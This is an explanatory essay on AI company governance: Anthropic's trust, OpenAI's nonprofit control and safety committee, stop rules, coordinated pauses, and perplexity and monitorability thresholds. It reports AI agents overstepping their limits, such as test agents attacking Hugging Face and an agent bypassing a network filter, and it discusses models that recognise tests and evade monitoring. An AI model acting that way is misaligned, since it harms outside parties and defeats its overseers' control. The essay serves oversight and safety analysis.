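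The trust was hard to judge in its early years because Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. Critics asked the company to publish it, or at least to let an independent person read it. Outsiders had to rely on summaries from the company and its lawyers, which omitted the exact percentages for an override. The lawyers' summary is detailed and candid about the stockholders' power, but it can't replace the agreement itself, which other lawyers could check for loopholes. The share sale forced Anthropic to disclose much more, three years after it had begun to cite the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

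Early appointments were slow. Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, had left by the spring of 2024, and critics complained that the trust hadn't replaced them and had left a board seat empty. Anthropic had argued in 2023 that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that phasing in the trust would leave room to correct mistakes. Those are reasonable grounds for the schedule, but they don't justify leaving seats empty once the trust had the right to fill them.

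The same two departures removed most of the trust's expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the present trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and Kingston finds foreign policy and economic disruption better represented than the danger of losing control of AI, though Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning about that danger. Trustees mainly choose directors and judge their conduct, so they don't need to run safety tests themselves. But trustees who can't tell a serious warning from a minor one have to rely on the company's explanation, which they are supposed to question.

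The final criticism is that investors can sue trustees who, in their view, neglect profit, but a hospital that fears an attack by a new model can't sue trustees who neglect safety. The trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, and Morley and colleagues note that Delaware's statute on purpose trusts permits this. Someone has to hold that right, and a suit should succeed only if the trustees have broken the trust's terms, but the arrangement still favors investors.

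People who want to defend the public purpose can sue the directors instead, if they buy enough shares. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, another Reuters report, puts the minimum at 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, and investors can combine their holdings to reach it. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so 2,000 people with $1,000 each could qualify. They would probably struggle to win, because Anthropic's directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider investors, the public benefit and the people affected. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

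Anthropic warned investors about its structure before they invested. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's statement that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Investors who accepted that risk in return for a share of the profits have less reason to complain about caution, and a weaker claim to an override, than people who invested without knowing about it.

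Anthropic could correct several of these weaknesses without giving the trustees control of daily business. It could require a court or independent arbitrator to find misconduct before anyone overrides the trust, and keep any block on a model in force until that finding. Trustees could have 30 days to fill an empty board seat and could keep a list of vetted replacements for emergencies. At least two trustees could be specialists in AI safety with their own paid technical staff. Giving people outside the company a right to enforce the trust would be the hardest change, because a purpose as wide as the benefit of humanity would let almost anyone sue. A public official, such as a state attorney general, could sue on the public's behalf.

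## Putting a company under a nonprofit

State attorneys general already oversee OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. A nonprofit has no owners who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the law gives that task to the state's attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", though only Delaware voters elect the attorney general.

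OpenAI is also the most instructive case of nonprofit control, because its nonprofit board used its strongest power, firing the CEO, and had to reverse the decision within five days.

### From a laboratory to a capped-profit company

In 2015, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with no company under it and no shares or investors. Its directors were responsible for everything it did. It relied on donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). This design made it hard to raise enough money, because donors rarely give billions of dollars for computers and a nonprofit can't sell shares in itself.

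In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under its control. Investors' returns were capped, and for the first investors the cap was 100 times their investment. If one of them put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

Besides the cap on investors' returns, two other terms limited their control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later changes, notes that the nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly and that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI. Under these terms, the nonprofit could in principle have built AGI and declined to sell it.

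### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Any four could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent.

- On Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did, and Brockman resigned that evening.
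- On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices.
- On Sunday, Altman came back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory of their own.
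- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

The directors later gave fuller reasons. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that former directors also testified about the decision in court in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.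 It also found that the directors had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to reply.

The directors held their legal power throughout. No court overturned the dismissal, and no investor had a vote on it. But the directors controlled little of what they needed to use that power. The dismissal put at risk an upcoming sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft could offer employees jobs and already had a licence to the technology. The directors also had no successor whom the staff would accept, and they had given staff no evidence that might have changed their minds.

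According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe, but the employees were threatening to continue building AGI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority. By Monday the directors could either reinstate a chief executive they distrusted, in a company they could still influence, or keep control of a company with about a tenth of its staff. Giving in may have been better for the mission even if every complaint about Altman was true.

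If a board has the legal power to dismiss someone, a court will recognise its decision to do so. But the power deters misconduct only if that person believes the board would be better off after using it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for health, education and science, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could challenge the plan because they both supervise the nonprofit. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

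The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It also held 26% of the ordinary equity at the time of the change. OpenAI abolished the profit caps, and the nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI.

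The Foundation can also remove directors. Shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, but only up to a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, shareholders other than the Foundation owned 74% of the company. If votes followed ownership, they would have needed about 90% of their own votes to remove a director without the Foundation's support. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of the company, so it could have blocked a removal by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation would still choose the replacements for any directors removed. Each sale of new shares dilutes the Foundation's equity and makes removal without its support slightly easier.

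Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements with OpenAI. One of the most important is a legal duty for OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against profit. For example, if a month's delay would cost shareholders $500 million but make an attack on hospitals less likely, the directors may not count that loss as a reason against delaying.

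They could still argue that the company needs the $500 million for safety research, so the delay would harm the mission. A purpose this broad allows them to justify commercial decisions as means to a charitable end. The duty is also limited to "safety and security issues", which OpenAI has not publicly defined, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying.

Another concession protects the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the Foundation's directors. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair can't be a director of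 the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

In case 1, this design is faster than Anthropic's trust because the committee can act directly. If the warning took two days to reach the committee and its members took three to decide, they could stop the release with five days to spare.

### Who can enforce the terms

Most of the concessions have a first enforcer inside OpenAI and a second one in state government:

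| Commitment | Who has to act | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation's board | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares; the attorneys general, if its directors breach their duty to the mission |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation, by removing them; the attorneys general, under the agreements |
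| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general, if the committee stays silent for commercial reasons |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board, whose decision prevails if the two disagree |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | OpenAI Group | The attorneys general |

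Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end the agreement, so a future attorney general could release the company from it. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. It must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement includes no explicit veto.

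One of OpenAI's best-known promises has weaker protection. Its 2018 Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The agreements require the company to publish the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

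Ordinary people can't enforce any of these terms. A hospital that fears an attack can complain to the attorneys general, who may decide to do nothing. This is still better than a trust that only the company and its stockholders can enforce, because voters can replace an attorney general who ignores such complaints, although people in other countries can't.

### The first year

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but neither he nor OpenAI has disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The length matters because executives have little reason to resist a short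 delay.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test for the committee, and there is no public sign that it had a chance to intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack began on 11 July. Fourteen days would have been enough time for the committee to meet and order a halt if someone had told it about the activity. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did, although it later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

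The incident also exposed a gap in the agreement's wording. The committee reviews both the development and deployment of models, but the agreement explicitly lets it halt only releases, and these models were unreleased. The committee's general power to require safeguards could cover internal tests, but it would be safer for the agreement to name them.

In September the campaign checked 20 commitments against the public record. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly because nothing suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission, the supply of staff and resources, and the independence of the company's board. One was partly met, one was uncertain, and two were not yet due. The campaign opposes the restructuring, but it gives OpenAI credit where the evidence allows. The eight presumptions mean that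 outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping many of its promises.

The campaign found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial as Kolter that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Yet the California agreement lets the Foundation's board decide what support it reasonably needs and requires the company to pay for it. If the committee lacks investigators, the Foundation has apparently not insisted on having them.

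On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano gave a subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, putting it at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Since he said this publicly on the day he joined, he is unlikely to approve releases just to avoid disagreement. He also remains an adviser to the American government's AI testing centre, where he has to stand aside from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

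His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

### Two attempts to use the courts

Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by shifting OpenAI towards profit. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that a nonprofit board still ran it, that it had accepted his gifts without promising to remain purely nonprofit, and that he wanted to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

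On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and that Musk planned to appeal. The trial was useful to outsiders mainly for its sworn testimony. If a rival had not sued, the public might not know that the committee had ever delayed a model.

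On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that he wants money and a court order against the practices. The allegations are unproven. A state could bring such claims against a company with no nonprofit above it, so the suit is little evidence of whether the agreements work. But it shows that the official who negotiated with OpenAI is prepared to take it to court.

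### Can directors oversee themselves?

Shortly after the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim somewhat, but the objection to overlapping boards remains, because the nine shared directors are both the actor and the forum. If they approved a dangerous release as directors of the company, they would then have to consider, as directors of the Foundation, whether to dismiss themselves.

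In *Our structure*, OpenAI replies that sharing directors helps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because two separate boards could receive different information, give managers conflicting orders and lose days arguing as a release approached. Shared directors can also hardly claim that the company hid something from the Foundation if they knew it as company directors.

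But the reply about coordination doesn't answer the charge of conflicts of interest. A separate board could stay informed by receiving the same papers and attending the same meetings, as Kolter already does at OpenAI without sitting on the company's board.

The agreements try to manage the conflict through yearly training on the directors' two sets of duties, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. They also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six people with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market on the Foundation's ten-person board in early September. Two of them, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, lead businesses that buy OpenAI's products. The Foundation had added them to both boards in July.

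The committee is better protected than the full board, since Kolter and Christiano serve only the Foundation. The Foundation's other nine directors also sit on the company's board. In case 2, after the committee blocks a profitable model, those nine could outvote the other two and narrow the committee's powers. They would have to notify California's attorney general first, but would not have to prove any misconduct. Accountability scores 1 here because the remedy depends on an attorney general's willingness to sue.

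### A checklist for nonprofit control

A nonprofit's right to appoint a company's directors is easy to verify from the charter. These questions help to establish whether it can use that right:

- Do most of the nonprofit's directors serve only the nonprofit? At OpenAI two of eleven do, and it would take six to make a majority. They should also have no business with the company, and someone other than the company's board should decide whether they are independent.
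- Does bad news reach the overseers without passing through the managers they oversee? Kolter receives whatever the company's directors receive, which is no help if nobody tells the directors. Engineers should have to report serious incidents to the committee within a day.
- Does the nonprofit have its own staff? Part-time directors can't examine thousands of test records. They need investigators and a lawyer who work for the nonprofit and whose careers don't depend on the company.
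- Can the nonprofit afford to say no? Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and it will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A reserve in other assets, large enough to pay for several years of oversight, would reduce its dependence on the company it supervises.
- Does it have a sanction that it can survive using? In 2023 the board went straight to the most drastic one. Delaying a release is easier to sustain, because it doesn't give employees a leader to follow elsewhere.

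The last question matters more as the company's finances tighten. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast and that the company hopes to list its shares next year. A long halt just before a listing could turn investors and staff against the Foundation again.

The Foundation can prepare for that now. It could agree on a successor to the chief executive, decide how it would explain a dismissal, and require the company to protect employees' pay during a safety halt. It could also ask major investors to promise not to recruit the staff as a group during a dispute. It should have the company write the committee's powers into its charter before the listing, so that new shareholders buy in on those terms.

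## Deciding when to stop, and deciding in time

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members still have to decide which test results justify a halt. If they wait until a worrying result to discuss this, they will do so while managers defend a launch date. A stop rule settles the question beforehand. It sets a capability threshold, a measured level of ability that requires extra safeguards or a halt, and names the people who must act when a model crosses it.

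### The parts of a stop rule

A complete rule has six parts. For a model that might break into computer networks, they could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model breaks into well-defended test networks in at least 20% of attempts |
| Measurement | Testers make 100 attempts with the model's safeguards switched off |
| Declaration | A named safety officer must announce the result within 24 hours |
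| Immediate effect | The release and all internal use stop, except for safety work |
| Review | An independent panel confirms or lifts the halt within 14 days |
| Resumption | Work restarts when new safeguards block at least 99% of the same attacks |

Testers switch off the safeguards because a thief who copied the model could do the same. The 24-hour deadline prevents the officer from delaying the decision with more tests until the launch is over. Without a condition for resuming work, a halt may last only until commercial pressure becomes too strong, or may never end.

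The number of attempts matters because luck affects the result. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, half the threshold. In 20 attempts, it has a 13% chance of succeeding at least four times and setting off a false alarm. A more dangerous model with a true rate of 30% has an 11% chance of succeeding fewer than four times and being missed. With 100 attempts, each error is less than 1% likely. More attempts take longer, so the officer could halt the release after a bad result in the first 20 and use the other 80 to decide whether to keep the halt.

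OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A model below Critical could run in internal tests without these safeguards, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

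### What a delay costs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, the growth during a decision is:

growth factor = 2^(months of delay ÷ 4)

| Delay | Example | Length of task AI can complete by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | An emergency panel | 8% longer |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's recent training delay | 27% longer |
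| 90 days | The longest waiting period Amodei proposes | 67% longer |
| 1 year | A new statute, if legislators hurry | 8 times as long |
| 2 years | Intelsat's first agreement | 64 times as long |

A legislature that started work when AI could do 16-hour tasks and took a year would finish when AI could do 128-hour tasks (about three weeks of full-time work). A panel starting at the same time and taking two weeks would finish when AI could do tasks a little over 17 hours long.

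The results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024, which would mean 17-fold growth in a year. The longer record from 2019 to 2025 gives about seven months, which would mean just over threefold growth. METR also warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows how closely the newest models follow the trend. In November METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

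Task length is only a rough guide to danger, because some abilities appear suddenly. Pachocki says OpenAI had given its models unsolved math problems for over a year before one upgraded model began producing groundbreaking results. A two-week delay could therefore matter much more than 8% suggests.

The calculation also assumes that training continues while people deliberate. If a developer stops training first and then deliberates, its models don't improve during the review, although its rivals' models do. This is the main reason to halt training immediately and take time over the review.

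### The Hugging Face attack as case 1

The danger in July 2026 came from an internal test rather than a planned release, but it raises the same questions as case 1 about who hears the warning and who can act on it. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain's reconstruction and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026).

| Date | Event | Who decided | What an outside body could have done |
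|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | The responders, who let the test continue | Order a halt, if OpenAI had to report such activity |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI patches it and resumes the tests | OpenAI | Demand evidence of safety before the tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody intervened | Cut off the agents' network access, if it had live monitoring |
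| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face | Tell every developer to check its own agents that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | OpenAI | Halt similar tests at other companies |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI | Set the length of the pause and the conditions for ending it |
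| 28 August | OpenAI lifts the hold on the large run | OpenAI | Approve or refuse the restart |

OpenAI made every decision about its own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by 30 July Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause training. The August pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models that OpenAI intended to deploy.

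Most of the delay appears to have come before anyone with authority over the whole company faced a decision. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents 23 days after the first warning and nine days after the attack began. Better voting rules would not have shortened this delay, but a duty to report suspicious activity to the outside body within a day might have. That body would then have had almost two weeks to act before the attack.

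That body might still have made the same mistake, since OpenAI's responders saw the warning signs and did not think they had to stop the test. A fixed rule would be more reliable than a second opinion. It could require a developer to stop any test in which agents act outside the test's boundaries, and to explain what happened before resuming. Speed scores 1 here because OpenAI could have stopped the test within hours but had no binding duty to do so.

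Ordinary reporting deadlines would not have helped much. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, SB 53, then a bill, gave developers 15 days to report security incidents. Counted from the start of the attack, that deadline would have fallen on 26 July, ten days after Hugging Face itself told the public.

The restart was also quick. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published their reports on the attack. The public had two days to read them before OpenAI lifted its hold.

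### Stopping alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for this change is that the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it. But Amodei, quoted by WPXI, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the exception could apply most of the time.

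In November Anthropic nonetheless delayed its next frontier model, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise counts against the claim that investors always punish caution, though one day's trading doesn't show that they like it.

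The delay still isn't a commitment for the future. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

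Later that month OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a better example of a working stop decision than the July response, because the company acted on test results before releasing the model to the public.

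Companies do pause voluntarily, even under great commercial pressure. But the company that paused also chose the trigger, the length and the condition for restarting. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", which it does not quantify, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### Stopping together

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose a developer scores its possible outcomes like this, and its rival does the same:

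| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer continues** | 4 | 2 |

Each side scores one point more by continuing than by pausing if its rival pauses, and two points more if its rival continues. Both therefore continue and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both paused.

Now suppose that continuing carries a penalty of 1.5 points, perhaps because the developer fears the catastrophe it might cause. Continuing then scores 2.5 if the rival pauses and 0.5 if the rival continues. The developer should pause if it expects its rival to pause, so reliable information about the rival could be enough. If a law raises the penalty above 2 points, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Regulators may thus be able to rely mainly on inspection when companies sincerely fear the technology, but they will need heavy fines for the rest.

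In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit the growth of AI capabilities to a certain rate per year. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers learn of it and pause related work too.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in favour of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao, compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival required coordination.

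Amodei's September essay took up the same phrase. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting all training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on how developers use the time, since a pause in which engineers only prepare the next training run would gain nothing.

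On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. If each generation took three months to build with the help of the one before, a developer could produce four a year without the wait and two or slightly more with it. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow about three and a half. He also wants authorities to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

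OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, written by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It has two principles. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. This limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants it to apply even to AI that shares human aims, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second is that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

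### Perplexity, the proposed measure

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, as Pachocki had suggested on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how much probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%:

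log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.2

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the log-perplexities Pachocki reports, and its middle column converts each into the typical probability a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

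| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that he can't predict |

Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of particular abilities because developers can measure it during pretraining and stop at an agreed score. They often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* adds that progress in pretraining should stay informative after today's benchmarks become too easy.

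Perplexity would still have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The gains between them came mainly from later training, which taught models to reason before answering. Scores have improved sharply again since GPT-5.3, but they still leave out whatever later training adds. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki accepts this weakness. A limit would therefore have to include tests of the finished system, as OpenAI proposes.

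Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second would break a lower limit of 0.70. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would remove this difference. Microsoft has tested a model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission, and it scored 0.819. That score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

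Companies normally want to look capable, but a binding limit would give them a reason to look less capable on the test. A developer could choose a sample that its model predicts badly, or report results from an early version of the model. An independent body should therefore hold the sample and run the test.

Other obstacles are easier to remove. Anthropic hasn't published its scores, and Mowshowitz suspects that securities law may prevent it from publishing them until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki hasn't set a first limit or a date.

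### Monitorability, the first condition

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and detect misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check it for plans to cheat. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' aims to weaken further, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. He says developers should achieve goals such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring before they pass the first threshold.

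This is a sensible condition to put first, because a developer that can't see what a model is doing will struggle to judge its other safeguards. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint.

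A workable version would need numerical thresholds. For example, testers could hide 1,000 examples of misconduct among 100,000 tasks and require the monitor to catch at least 990 of them while raising false alarms on no more than 1% of the other tasks. A monitor that barely passed would still miss ten examples, and staff would have to separate 990 real alarms from up to 990 false ones. Even a monitor with a perfect score might miss a model that hides its intentions better than the testers' examples do.

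### Acting fast with public consent

To combine a fast halt with consent given in advance, the law could divide the work as follows:

1. Before any emergency, legislators set the thresholds, name the official in charge and limit the official's powers.
2. When a model crosses a threshold, its release and internal use stop automatically.
3. Within 24 hours, the official publishes the reasons for the halt, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
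4. Within 14 days, an independent panel hears the developer and people who speak for those at risk, and confirms or lifts the halt.
5. After 60 days, the halt expires unless a committee of legislators renews it.

The official also needs the power to stop a danger that legislators have not foreseen. Because the public has agreed to less in advance in these cases, this power should expire sooner, perhaps after three days, unless the panel extends it.

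Expiry dates on halts can favour the developer, which may only have to wait until a divided committee fails to vote. One remedy is a company-wide halt on training that could expire after 60 days, while the dangerous model would stay unreleased until it met the condition for resumption.

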